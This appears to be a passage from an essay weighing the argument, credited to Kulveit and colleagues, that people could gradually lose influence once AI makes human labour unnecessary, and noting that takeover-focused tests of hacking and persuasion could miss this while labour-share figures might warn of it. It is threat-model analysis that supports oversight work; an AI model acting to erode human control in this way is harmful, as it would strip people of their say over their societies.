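The claim that people would lose their influence once nobody needed their work is also hard to test. Shareholders and pensioners already have influence without working, because they have property and votes. If people owned the AI companies, or taxed them and shared out the money, they might keep control in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments can take away both property and votes, and that both have only ever existed in societies that depended on human labour. They may be right, but for the same reason we can't tell from history how long property and votes would last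 without that dependence.

A government watching only for a takeover could miss this process. Tests of hacking and persuasion would not detect it, and every AI involved might be obedient. Workers' share of national income and their share of taxes paid would be better warning signs.
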